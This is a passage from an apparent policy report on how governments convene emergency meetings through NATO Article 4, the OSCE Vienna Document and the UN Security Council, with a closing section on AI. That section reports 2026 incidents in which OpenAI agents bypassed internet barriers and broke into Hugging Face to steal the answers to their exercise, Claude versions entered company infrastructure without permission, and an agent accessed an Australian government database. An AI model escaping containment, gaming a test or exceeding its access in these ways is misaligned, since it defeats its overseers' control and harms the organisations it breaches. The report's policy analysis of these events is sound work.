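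By most measures this was more serious than either incident of 2025. The Kh-101 is a large weapon built to destroy ground targets, and NATO had failed to stop any of the three. Kommersant (2026), a privately owned Russian newspaper, reported that Poland had planned to invoke Article 4 but settled for an extraordinary meeting of the allies. NATO's diplomats held emergency talks the following week.

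The table sets these meetings beside the earlier ones.

| Incident | Article 4 request? | NATO meeting | Military response soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Ukraine, 24 February 2022 | Yes, by eight allies | Same day | Defence plans activated; forces sent east |
| Drones over Poland, 10 September 2025 | Yes, by Poland | Same day | Eastern Sentry, after two days |
| Jets over Estonia, 19 September 2025 | Yes, by Estonia | After four days | No new operation |
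| Incidents in Poland and Romania, summer 2026 | No | 12 August | No new tasks |
| Missiles in Poland, 20 November 2026 | No | The following week | A surveillance plane; more equipment under study |

The two fastest meetings both followed formal requests, but in 2022 a war had just started and in 2025 the ambassadors were due to meet anyway. The military response seems to have depended more on what had happened and what the commander could already do than on whether anyone had invoked Article 4.

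### Do allies ask too often or too rarely?

Poland's decision in November came during an argument about how often allies should use Article 4. The newsletter Rapporteur reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Secretary General's office had advised allies to hold back. According to Kommersant's summary of that report, the office feared that frequent use would make the procedure meaningless. It is unclear whether the advice influenced Warsaw.

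After the Estonian incident, officials had given Fox News a similar account, reported in *Concerns grow over Russian incursions into NATO airspace*. They said Rutte told Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, in a call on the day of the incursion that Article 4 would quickly lose its impact if allies invoked it over every drone, jet and cyberattack. One source said Rutte had raised his voice. A NATO spokesperson confirmed the call but said Rutte had supported Estonia throughout, and an Estonian government spokesman also described the conversation as supportive.

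Both accounts rest on anonymous sources, but they are consistent, and the worry is reasonable for someone in Rutte's job. He chairs the meetings and has to tell reporters afterwards what they achieved. A series of formal consultations that ended in nearly identical statements would make the alliance look weak.

There is little evidence that allies were overusing the article, though, and governments were already holding back when Rutte's office reportedly asked them to. They invoked it twice in September 2025 and not at all in the following fourteen months. The allies' statement on Estonia listed recent airspace violations in Finland, Latvia, Lithuania, Norway and Romania, none of which had asked for consultations over them. Denmark considered asking after drones flew over its airports in September 2025, but did not go ahead.

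NATO launched a new operation, Eastern Sentry, after the first request of September 2025, while the second request produced only a statement. This is consistent with repetition weakening the effect, but Eastern Sentry already covered Estonia by the second request, so there was less left to announce. The argument for keeping requests rare is also partly circular, as it is for Article 99.

Other commentators think the allies are too timid. Benjamin Schmitt, a senior fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, told a panel at the Polish embassy in London that European countries were still too reluctant to invoke Article 4, given the number of Russian threats. He saw an imbalance between NATO's practical and political responses to Russia, Army Technology reported. After the missiles of November 2026, the *Daily Telegraph* published the view that Poland's decision not to use Article 4 would embolden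 the Kremlin. A British analyst compared Russia to a doctor who tests a knee's reflex and taps harder each time because the European knee barely moves, according to Gazeta.pl's *"Daily Telegraph": Brak zdecydowanej reakcji Polski obnaża kruchość NATO*. Euronews' *NATO's deterrence 'weakened' by lack of response to Russian attacks* (2026) had reported a similar concern in September.

If that view were right, Russia should have behaved more carefully after the formal consultations of 2025. Any added caution did not last long, since missiles and drones were landing in Poland and Romania the next summer. The informal meeting of August 2026 did not stop the missiles in November either. Russia may have been watching what NATO did with its aircraft and air defences, in which case the legal basis for a meeting in Brussels would matter very little to it.

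The two sides partly disagree about whom a request is meant to influence. As a warning to Russia, Article 4 may well work better when allies use it sparingly. But a government can also use it to press its allies for help, and then it matters whether the government asks for something specific. In 2003 Turkey's request for help with its own defence gave Belgium and Germany something they could eventually agree to. In early December 2026, according to ABC News, NATO's top diplomats were still waiting to hear what more Poland might want. A formal request with a list of needs might have been more useful than another expression of solidarity, although Poland could have presented the same list at an ordinary meeting.

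As Secretary General, Rutte has no power to reject a request, and Estonia made one in 2025 regardless of what he said by telephone. But he may be able to persuade a government not to ask. A small country that relies on its allies' jets to police its airspace has good reason to listen when the alliance's most senior official asks it to wait, and outsiders will seldom learn about requests that governments decided not to make. UN Secretaries-General have faced the same kind of quiet pressure over Article 99.

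### What the allies could agree on by December

By the time NATO's foreign ministers met in Brussels on 2 December 2026, the debate had moved from how to consult to how to respond. Polish politicians were again calling for their forces to shoot down Russian missiles and drones over Ukraine, before they reached Poland. Sikorski had told Polish radio that a missile approaching the border was already a direct threat, so shooting it down at Ukraine's request "would qualify as self-defense", and that Ukraine had made such a request. But he remained cautious, partly because falling debris could cause damage.

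The day before the meeting, Rutte said of this proposal that "there is no consensus". The ministers did not reach one at the meeting, Stan (2026) reported that evening in *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO în privința solicitării majore formulate de Polonia*. They also failed to agree on any other new measures to stop Russian provocations, according to a Politico report cited in Gazeta.pl's *"Rozczarowanie" na szczycie NATO*. Some allies warned that a tougher response could escalate the conflict.

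They had less trouble with steps confined to allied territory. Grynkewich had sent a surveillance plane after the missiles fell and was considering what other equipment to deploy to Poland. An American official told reporters that the United States was also talking to Poland about how shooting down missiles over Ukraine might work.

Invoking Article 4 would probably not have changed any of this. The allies had already held emergency talks, and their foreign ministers then discussed the question in person. Some governments did not want to risk a clash with Russia over Ukraine, and under the consensus rule any one of them could block a decision.

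If Sikorski is right about self-defence, Poland could act without a NATO decision, alone or with willing allies. Its government would presumably first want to know whether the other allies would support it if Russia retaliated. Under Article 5 each ally decides for itself what help to send, so Poland would need those assurances from individual governments, above all the US government.

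## The OSCE Vienna Document: demanding an explanation of unusual military activity

The Vienna Document lets one government put written questions to another about its troop movements and gives the other 48 hours to answer. This goes further than the NATO and Security Council meetings about the Russian jets over Estonia. NATO met without Russia, and Russia's representative at the Security Council could choose how much to say.

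The Vienna Document is an agreement among the 57 participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia, Ukraine, the United States and every other member of NATO. The first version dates from 1990, as the Cold War was ending, and the latest from 2011. It commits the states to exchange information about their armed forces, announce large exercises in advance and accept inspections. The document is not a treaty, so these commitments are politically but not legally binding.

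### Three steps of 48 hours

Chapter III of the document, on reducing risks, requires states to consult each other about "unusual and unscheduled activities of their military forces outside their normal peacetime locations" that are "militarily significant". It sets no troop threshold for these activities, whereas Chapter V requires advance notice of any activity involving at least 9,000 troops.

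A worried state can take up to three steps:

1. It sends the other state a written request for an explanation. The reply is due within 48 hours and must contain "answers to questions raised" and whatever else is needed to "dispel the concern".
2. If the reply does not satisfy it, it can ask for a meeting with the other state, to take place within another 48 hours. The OSCE's chair, a post that a different country holds each year, runs the meeting, and other interested states can attend.
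3. It can then ask for a meeting of all participating states, again within 48 hours. Two OSCE bodies sit together for this: the Permanent Council, which handles political business, and the Forum for Security Co-operation, which handles military matters. They assess the situation and recommend ways to calm it.

A government that takes each step without delay can therefore get from its first question to a meeting of all 57 states within six days. It does not have to share a border with the state it is questioning.

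### February 2022: the clock in use

By the American count, Russia had about 100,000 troops in and near Ukraine at the end of January 2022. More were arriving in Belarus for a joint exercise called Union Resolve 2022. Lithuania, also acting for Estonia and Latvia, questioned Belarus on 9 February, and Ukraine questioned Russia two days later. Most of the meeting dates below come from OSCE's *1355th Plenary Meeting of the Council* (2022).

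| Date | Days before the invasion | Ukraine's questions to Russia | The Baltic states' questions to Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 9 February | 15 | – | Lithuania sends the request |
| Friday 11 February | 13 | Ukraine sends its request | Belarus replies (Belarus dates its reply 12 February) |
| Sunday 13 February | 11 | Ukraine asks for a meeting | – |
| Monday 14 February | 10 | Russia says it will not attend | First meeting: Belarus attends, Russia does not |
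| Tuesday 15 February | 9 | First meeting: Russia stays away | – |
| Wednesday 16 February | 8 | Ukraine asks for a meeting of all states | Meeting of all states: Belarus attends, Russia does not |
| Friday 18 February | 6 | Meeting of all states: Russia stays away | – |
| Thursday 24 February | 0 | Russia invades Ukraine | Russian troops also attack from Belarus |

Ukraine wanted to know the purpose, exact location and end date of Russia's activities, and which units and types of equipment were involved. Late on the Sunday, Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, said Russia had failed to respond in time, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine calls for urgent OSCE meeting after Russia ignores Kyiv request*.

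The Russian Foreign Ministry gave a different account in Embassy Life's *Response of the official representative of the Russian Foreign Ministry*. It said Russia had replied that it was doing nothing "unusual" near Ukraine, so there were no grounds for using the mechanism. It also accused Ukraine of massing its own forces and trying to divert attention from them. Canada, which was highly critical of Russia, also referred to a Russian "response" that did not try to address Ukraine's concerns. Russia therefore probably replied but answered none of the questions.

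Russia's argument exposed a gap in Chapter III, which does not specify who decides whether an activity is unusual. Sweden's delegation answered that the document does not leave this decision to the questioned state, which must try in good faith to resolve a concern once another state has raised it. Sweden had the better reading, since a right to ask questions would be of little use if the questioned state could dismiss them as invalid. But nobody in Vienna had the authority to enforce that reading.

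Russia was still willing to discuss the crisis at the OSCE in Vienna, but not at the meetings where other governments had called it to answer specific questions. On Thursday 17 February, between the two meetings of all states, its delegation attended the Permanent Council's ordinary weekly session, where it mocked the "myth" of an imminent invasion, listed the dates that had passed without one and added, "Now, apparently, there will be new dates." It could also quote Ukrainian officials, since President Zelenskyy had asked for proof that Russia was preparing an attack.

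The last of those meetings, on 18 February, lasted just over two hours. According to OSCE's *85th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022), Ukraine estimated that Russia had between 126,500 and 150,000 troops near its border and in Crimea, with more than 1,800 tanks. The United States put the total at 169,000 to 190,000, but also counted Russian-led forces in eastern Ukraine and internal security units. A proper Russian reply would have given the numbers, but without one, governments could only compare their own estimates.

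Ukraine, the European Union and the United States recommended that Russia disclose its numbers, pull back and invite foreign officers to visit the areas in question. The Americans wanted the visit to include a helicopter flight. The OSCE takes decisions by consensus. Russia had already told TASS, the Russian state news agency, that it objected to any decision at the meeting, and the states adopted none. Ukraine's delegate said the meeting should not end with proposals "which Russia most likely would ignore anyway", and asked governments to use the recommendations as a basis for action in Brussels and other capitals.

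### Belarus answered, but said little more

Belarus replied to the Baltic states and came to both meetings. In its statement of 14 February, the Delegation of Belarus (2022) argued that Union Resolve was too small to require advance notice, and said that Belarus had nevertheless briefed military attachés and invited Lithuanian and Latvian observers.

Lithuania did not believe the claim about size. It pointed out that a Belarusian general had said in January that almost all his country's armed forces would take part, along with Russian units. The invited observers could come only for the last three days of the exercise. Belarus had also turned down a Latvian inspection request, citing the pandemic, according to the American statement in the OSCE's *84th (Special) Joint Meeting of the Permanent Council* (2022).

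The Belarusian reply did contain one useful admission, that some Russian units in the country were doing tasks outside the exercise. Belarus said they were helping to defend its border, but did not say how many Russian soldiers were there or when they would leave. The Baltic states had asked the right questions, but Belarus, which took part politely, told them hardly more than a government that stayed away. Ukraine thought most of the soldiers were along its northern border. Eight days after the second meeting, Russian troops crossed that border into Ukraine.

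Belarus complained that the Baltic states were playing politics, and that it had learned of their reaction from media reports that quoted its own reply. Both complaints have some merit. Latvia's delegate said openly that the process was not about Belarus but about the foreign troops around Ukraine, and a government that expects the press to quote its answers will write them cautiously. Even so, if there was a date for the Russians' departure, Belarus could have given it without embarrassment.

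### Earlier uses, from Yugoslavia to the spring of 2021

The Belarusian delegation also counted several past uses of the mechanism in 1991 (the year Yugoslavia began to break up), one in 1999, three in 2008, and several more in 2014 (the year Russia annexed Crimea) and 2021. It concluded that none had done any good. Belarus had an obvious interest in saying so, but the better-documented cases mostly support its conclusion.

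In 1999, when NATO bombed Yugoslavia, Belarus itself sent requests to several countries. It says that some ignored them and that it never got the information it needed. If that is accurate, Russia was not the first government to dismiss such requests. Russia and Georgia both used the Chapter III mechanism in 2008, the year they went to war, and their requests led to several meetings.

The closest precedent for February 2022 came ten months earlier, when Russia was also building up its forces near Ukraine. On 7 April 2021, Ukraine asked Russia to explain its troop movements. Russia gave no explanation and boycotted a meeting on 10 April. On 12 April, Ukraine requested a meeting of all participating states, which its ambassador said the chair had to arrange within 48 hours (Ukrinform, *Ukraine initiates new OSCE meeting over Russian troops at border*). The states met on 14 April. Russia seems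 to have spoken this time, because the U.S. Mission to the OSCE (2021) exercised a right of reply to it.

Russia did not invade that spring, but there is little reason to credit the meetings. On 27 May 2021, the U.S. Mission to the OSCE said in *Russia’s Ongoing Aggression Against Ukraine and Illegal Occupation of Crimea* that Russia had still not given a substantive answer and that significant forces remained in place. Ukraine's delegate said in 2022 that Russia had announced a withdrawal in April 2021 but left equipment near the border.

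### A public record, but no facts and no delay

Using the mechanism in 2022 left a dated, public record. Six days before the invasion, anyone could read what Ukraine had asked, that Russia had refused to discuss it, and how many troops other governments believed were there. Russia had also denied in writing that it was doing anything unusual. Ukraine's delegate said 44 states attended the 15 February meeting, so Russia could hardly present the matter as a quarrel with one neighbour.

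Governments have used that record since. On the day of the invasion, the OSCE's Secretary General, Helga Schmid, said "Russia chose force over dialogue". When Russia suggested four years later that others had pushed it out of the OSCE, the UK government answered in *Correcting Russia’s false claims about the OSCE* that states had made full use of the Vienna Document before the war to seek transparency.

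The record did not help anyone predict the attack. A refusal to answer was not a reliable warning sign, even though a government with nothing to hide loses little by replying. Russia had also evaded Ukraine's questions in April 2021 and did not invade then. Governments learned far more from satellite images and intelligence, which they had before anyone sent a request.

There is no sign that the process delayed the invasion either. Belarus claimed that using the mechanism made tensions worse, but this is unconvincing because the build-up was well under way before the first request.

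This test may be too harsh. Chapter III was written to prevent wars that start when one army mistakes another's exercise for an attack. A government that is only holding an exercise has good reason to answer quickly, and a question settled by a prompt reply would attract little attention. The known cases mostly come from wars or the months before them, when the questioned state had something to hide or no wish to be judged.

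### Deadlines and a duty to answer

The Vienna Document sets a deadline and obliges the state causing the alarm to explain itself, whereas Article 99 and Article 4 do neither. The OSCE also includes both sides, unlike NATO. The suspected state cannot stop a meeting, though it can block a decision.

The deadlines for meetings worked well. The Swedish chair in 2021 and the Polish chair in 2022 arranged the meetings promptly, even though Russia objected. A chair has nothing to gain by refusing and would look bad if it did. But the duty to answer falls on the one government that may want to keep its plans secret, and the OSCE cannot penalise it for saying nothing.

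Even with deadlines, seven days passed between the first request and the meeting of all states in April 2021 and in both cases of February 2022. The Security Council and the North Atlantic Council have often met within a day. The OSCE procedure is slower because it gives the questioned state two chances to explain before everyone meets. That is sensible if the alarm may be false, but it loses a week if the questioned state is stalling.

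Ukraine did not have to wait for the OSCE before turning to other bodies. The Security Council had already discussed the build-up on 31 January, at the request of the United States. A government can use the Vienna procedure while also making a request to another body, and can cite a missing or evasive reply in its case there.

### The Vienna Document in 2026

The 2011 version appears to still be in place, although states had agreed to reissue the document at least every five years. According to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, states discussed proposals around 2016 to strengthen Chapter III and add independent fact-finding missions, which might have supplied some of the facts that Russia withheld. In December 2020, 43 states, three quarters of the membership, declared that they wanted an update, but changing the document requires consensus.

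The Forum for Security Co-operation still meets. At its 1,141st meeting, on 1 July 2026, Russia's delegation accused NATO of using Ukraine as a testing ground for weapons, according to a statement circulated by the OSCE (2026). A state could presumably still send a request under Chapter III and get its meetings, but it is less clear that Russia would answer the request. Yulia Zhdanova, who leads Russia's delegation to the arms control talks in Vienna, said in early December that talks with the West on conventional weapons were not viable until the causes of the present crisis were dealt with, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Rússia afirma que crise de segurança inviabiliza diálogo sobre armas* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026) reported that she also doubted the OSCE should have a role in any future arms control system.

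Other parts of Europe's arms control system are also breaking down. In September 2026 Ukraine suspended a 1996 agreement that limited where it could station conventional weapons, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine Suspends Document Setting Limits Under Treaty on Conventional Armaments*.

Miotto's *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* proposes that states draw on the document to make their military uses of AI more transparent and predictable to each other. States could fairly easily copy the 48-hour deadlines, but they would have more trouble checking the replies. In 2022 other governments could tell that Russia's denial was false because satellites can photograph tanks, but satellite images show very little about what software is doing.

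## Disease and artificial intelligence before the Security Council

Anyone who wanted the Security Council to act on an epidemic or a runaway AI system would have to persuade its members that a non-military danger can threaten international peace and security. Governments might be less sure of this than they were in Vienna, when Russia refused to explain its troop movements and nobody doubted that tanks near a border were a matter of security.

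Article 39 of the UN Charter lets the Security Council determine that a threat to the peace exists but does not define one, so nine members can call almost anything a threat if no permanent member vetoes the decision. In January 1992, at the Council's first meeting of heads of state and government, the members agreed that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. Discussing a danger takes less agreement than declaring it a threat, because permanent members cannot veto the agenda.

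The Council first discussed a disease in January 2000, when the United States used its presidency to hold a meeting on AIDS in Africa. That July, it said in resolution 1308 that the epidemic, "if unchecked, may pose a risk to stability and security". The Council went further in 2014 in its response to Ebola.

### Ebola, September 2014

Guinea confirmed an outbreak of Ebola in March 2014, and it soon spread to Liberia and Sierra Leone. The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared an international emergency on 8 August. Three weeks later the presidents of the three countries wrote to Ban Ki-moon asking for a coordinated international response. On 9 September Liberia's defence minister told a Council briefing on the UN peacekeeping mission there that the disease threatened the country's existence as a nation. The following Monday the United States, which again held the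 Council presidency, announced an emergency meeting for Thursday 18 September.

Ban and the head of the WHO spoke at that meeting, and Jackson Niamah, a Liberian health worker with the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, spoke by video from Monrovia. The members then unanimously adopted resolution 2177, determining that "the unprecedented extent of the Ebola outbreak in Africa constitutes a threat" to international peace and security. About 130 states had co-sponsored the resolution.

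The Council members' reasoning was more political than medical. Liberia and Sierra Leone had both come out of civil wars little more than a decade earlier, and the members wrote that the outbreak was undermining the affected countries' stability and could lead to unrest. An AI incident that cut off a country's electricity or payments might pass the threshold in the same way, and the members could respond to the disorder without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is in general.

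The Council called on governments to send staff and supplies and to lift travel restrictions, but did not order them to. The next day the General Assembly backed Ban's plan for an emergency health mission. President Barack Obama had already announced on 16 September that the United States would send up to 3,000 troops to help, so some of the response would have come without the resolution. The vote was also easy, because the affected governments wanted help and no permanent member had reason to fear that the Council would blame it for the outbreak.

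### COVID-19, 2020

The WHO described COVID-19 as a pandemic on 11 March 2020. China, which held the Council's presidency that month, did not schedule a meeting on the pandemic. No other member used Rule 2 to force one. On 23 March Guterres appealed for a worldwide ceasefire so that health workers could reach people in war zones. Nine of the Council's ten elected members then asked for a meeting, which took place on 9 April as a closed video conference. Guterres told them the pandemic posed "a significant threat to the maintenance of international peace and security". This was close to the language of Article 99, but he did not invoke it.

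France and Tunisia drafted a resolution supporting the ceasefire, and the United States and China argued for weeks about the wording. The United States first wanted the Council to mention that the virus came from China. Later the two governments disagreed about whether to mention the WHO. President Donald Trump had suspended American funding for the agency, accusing it of favouring China. His diplomats would not accept a reference to it, while China insisted on one. On 8 May the United States rejected a compromise that mentioned only "specialized health agencies".

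The Council's members unanimously adopted resolution 2532 on 1 July, 100 days after Guterres's appeal. They demanded a general halt to fighting in the conflicts on the Council's agenda and called for a humanitarian pause of at least 90 days, but most wars went on. The resolution does not name the WHO but refers to a General Assembly resolution that does. The General Assembly had adopted its first resolution on the pandemic in early April.

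By July 2020 more than 500,000 people had died of COVID-19, while Ebola had caused about 2,600 reported deaths when the Council met in September 2014. Yet the members wrote only that the pandemic was "likely to endanger" international peace and security, which is weaker than calling it a threat. Relations between the major powers apparently affected the wording more than the number of deaths did.

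COVID-19 is probably the closer precedent for an AI crisis. The most capable models come from American and Chinese companies, so a resolution describing what went wrong would likely embarrass the United States or China, both permanent members. The Council may also fail to agree that a danger falls within its remit. In December 2021, twelve members supported a draft resolution on climate change and security, but Russia vetoed it, arguing that it would turn a scientific and economic question into a political one.

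### Five formal meetings on AI

The Council has held at least five meetings on AI, not counting the informal Arria-formula meetings. The speakers at a briefing are normally the Council's members and a few invited guests, while other UN members can also speak at an open debate.

| Date | Called by | Format | Notice | Invited speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | United Kingdom | High-level briefing | 15 days | Guterres; Jack Clark of Anthropic; Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences |
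| 19 December 2024 | United States | High-level briefing | Unclear; a planned event | Guterres; Yann LeCun of Meta; Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University |
| 24 September 2025 | South Korea | High-level open debate | More than three weeks | Guterres; Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal; Yejin Choi of Stanford |
| 23 September 2026 | France | High-level briefing | At least nine days | Bengio; Sam Altman of OpenAI; Dario Amodei of Anthropic; Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |
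| 24 November 2026 | Probably Latvia, which held the presidency | Open debate | Unclear | Guterres, among others |

None of the five appears to have produced a resolution or an agreed statement. On 31 December 2025, four of the fifteen members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) issued a joint statement, which was the nearest thing to a result. According to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*, they promised to "remain seized of the implications of AI" for the Council's work but took no position on how to govern it.

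The British foreign secretary, James Cleverly, chaired the first meeting. ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence* reports that China said AI should not become a "runaway horse", while the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Clark argued that governments could not leave AI development to companies alone. Russia questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI.

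In December 2024 the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, chaired a Security Council discussion of the opportunities and risks of AI, according to Digital Watch's *9821st meeting*. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, spoke in favour of open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

South Korea made a meeting on AI the main event of its Council presidency in September 2025. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) listed the meeting as a briefing, but it became an open debate chaired by President Lee Jae Myung. The *October 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) records that the debate began on 24 September and continued over the next two days. Many speakers were presidents and ministers in New York for the General Assembly.

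Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, told the meeting by video that some systems could surpass most people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years. He said scientists did not know how to build AI that would always follow instructions, and that it might one day "operate irreversibly outside of anyone's control", according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He asked governments to plan for this even if they thought it unlikely. Choi was more worried that a handful of companies in a few countries build all the most advanced models, and called for smaller models that more people could afford to develop.

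The November 2026 debate was about resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change, and it covered drones and other weapons as well as AI. Guterres told ambassadors that "killer robots must have no place in our future", according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). He named three risks to peace from unregulated AI: its use on the battlefield, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between countries. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he also said the Council had a "special duty" to stop competition over new technologies from destabilising international peace. The day before, he had called for a global framework on AI risks within a year.

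### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Of the five meetings, only the French one arose from specific AI incidents. It was also the Council's first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, called and chaired the meeting. He later gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026), writing that between 9 and 13 July OpenAI models had bypassed the barriers meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a Franco-American platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to the exercise they had been set. He also cited incidents in which versions of Anthropic's Claude entered a company's infrastructure without permission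 and tried to release malicious code under false identities. France judged the danger serious enough to bring to the Council, and Barrot thought it naive to suppose that governments knew of every such incident.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the OpenAI agents over five days. Bengio, co-chair of a UN scientific panel on AI, told the ambassadors that such agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies of using warnings as marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He also rejected the companies' argument that competition prevents them from slowing down, saying the race resulted from their own choices.

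Altman attended in person, while Amodei and Delangue spoke by video. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "If managed poorly, I even believe that AI could be a risk to humanity." Altman told the members that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. He thought companies should build a system only if they could show strong evidence that people could monitor it and keep it safe.

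The briefers came closest to agreement on reporting incidents. According to Xinhua, Bengio wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, and Amodei proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Altman asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new threats. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to hand over full records of their agents' actions. He also warned that science-fiction imagery was frightening the public and that governments should not base decisions on it.

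These proposals concern what happens before anyone can use a convening right. A government can bring an incident to the Council only if it knows about it. While the Council was discussing AI that day, the Australian government was dealing with an AI incident. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into an official database of health statistics. Information Age reported in November that the breach dated from June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

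### Was any of these meetings urgent?

The timetable of the French meeting does not support its description as an "emergency" session in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks* (Swartz, 2026). On 14 September, a French diplomatic source already expected it to take place the following week, during the General Assembly, according to *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU la semaine prochaine* (Lecourrier.vn, 2026). By convention, the Council usually meets within two days of an urgent request. The French also had time to arrange four speakers and announce their order, as *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported the day before the meeting.

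The meeting took place 72 days after the intrusion at Hugging Face ended. For Ebola, the Council had met 41 days after the WHO declared an emergency, and for COVID-19, 29 days after the WHO called it a pandemic. These intervals are only roughly comparable, since France was responding to several incidents and the danger at Hugging Face had passed. But as a permanent member, France could have asked for a meeting in July under Rule 2. It waited until it held the presidency and many foreign ministers were in New York. Waiting brought the meeting more attention, but the delay would have been far too long for an incident still under way.

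The other meetings on AI were planned events. The Council seems to have come closest to an urgent meeting involving digital technology in early January 2026, when it discussed an American military operation in Venezuela. According to the Stimson Center, cyber operations reportedly played a supporting role in the operation, but the Council met because of the military action.

### No AI incident raised under Articles 99, 35 or 4

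There is no public record of anyone raising an AI incident under Article 99 or Article 35 of the UN Charter, or under NATO's Article 4. Private warnings are possible, but a formal use of any of these rights would probably have become public.

Days before the General Assembly opened in September 2026, Guterres listed runaway AI among "three existential threats", along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality. Article 99 requires only that, in his opinion, a matter may threaten international peace, and he could hardly argue that a threat he considers existential falls short of that. His reasons for not using the article are not public. A letter in September would have added little because France was already arranging a meeting, just as the Gaza letter added little when the Council was already meeting. A letter in July might have brought the meeting forward.

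Article 35 would have suited the Hugging Face incident less well. It requires a dispute, or a situation that might cause international friction, but this was one private company's software breaking into another company, and neither France nor the United States was accusing the other of anything. The Australian case would have fit better, because an American company's agent had entered a foreign government's system, but there is no sign that Australia asked the Council to meet. It may have preferred to deal with OpenAI and Washington directly, as most governments would with a friendly country.

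All nine requests for consultations at NATO so far have concerned military threats or terrorism. Article 4 does not rule out consultations over an AI incident, since it applies whenever any ally believes a member's security is threatened.

### Is the Council the right place?

France argues that AI falls within the Council's remit because it gives more people access to expertise that they could use for cyberattacks or for chemical and biological weapons. This is a stronger legal argument than one based on loss of control, because the Council has acted on such dangers before. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, required all states to keep terrorists and other non-state groups from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. The resolution was preventive, and it bound even governments that had threatened nobody. The Council has no comparable resolution on machines that act against their operators'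 wishes.

The United States objects more to the Council governing AI than to the Council discussing it. It called one of these meetings itself under President Joe Biden, and it kept attending under Trump even as its position hardened. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* notes that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, represented the country in 2025. He told the Council that his government would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI. The American delegation also described "so-called 'existential risks'" as an ideological fixation that endangered progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

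Kratsios was somewhat milder in 2026, after the summer's incidents. He said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", which accepts that dialogue can take place. He also said that rapid progress at the frontier was no reason to pause, Xinhua reported. The United States could not veto another discussion, but it could veto a resolution that set rules for its companies. A resolution that only requested information about one incident might have a better chance of passing.

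China is more favourable to the UN, though not necessarily to the Security Council. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. In November 2026, according to Xinhua, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for the UN to be the main channel for governing technology and for AI to stay under human control. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security and using technology to build rival blocs. The General Assembly, where developing countries have a large majority, would suit those aims better than the Council, where the United States has a veto.

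Fu also said that new technology had greatly shortened the time between receiving information and acting on it. He argued that the more urgent a situation became, the more governments should stay calm and leave room for diplomacy. An early meeting could provide that room, but a government under suspicion could use the same argument to delay one.

Russia has been the most consistent sceptic. Before the 2025 debate it worried that the Council would pre-empt expert groups already working on autonomous weapons and digital security, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In September 2026 its deputy representative agreed that people must keep control of AI, but said each state should choose its own controls. He wanted any international dialogue to be between governments and based on consensus. This may have been partly a complaint that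 three of the four briefers at the meeting ran companies.

Other governments are divided too. Britain's foreign secretary told the same meeting that governments must make AI companies more transparent and prepare better for accidents. In 2025 Poland's president, Karol Nawrocki, thought the Council could take the lead on rules for AI in armed conflict, and Greece's prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, urged it to govern AI as it had once dealt with nuclear weapons. Panama and Sierra Leone wanted international rules but did not insist that the Council write them. Some Council members preferred to leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised bodies, to avoid duplicating their work. In November 2026 the representative of India, which was not on the Council, said that AI analysis and satellite imagery could help the UN anticipate crises, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Calls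 for Human Oversight in AI Use During Armed Conflicts* (2026).

Much of this disagreement is about who should write permanent rules, and the sceptics have a good case on that question. Fifteen governments, five of them with vetoes, are a poor substitute for a body in which every country has a say. The sceptics' case is weaker in an emergency. In 2014 the Council met for one afternoon and gave an outbreak more political attention, without trying to replace the WHO, write health regulations or take over the medical work. It could do the same after an AI incident while the General Assembly went on discussing standards, as long as the United States and China were both willing to let a resolution pass.

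## Existing channels and proposals for calling states together over AI

Since 2024, governments have set up or promised several channels for AI risks, so the Security Council is no longer the only place to take an AI incident. These channels can spread information and advice, but none gives a single government or official the right to make other governments meet at short notice.

### The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue

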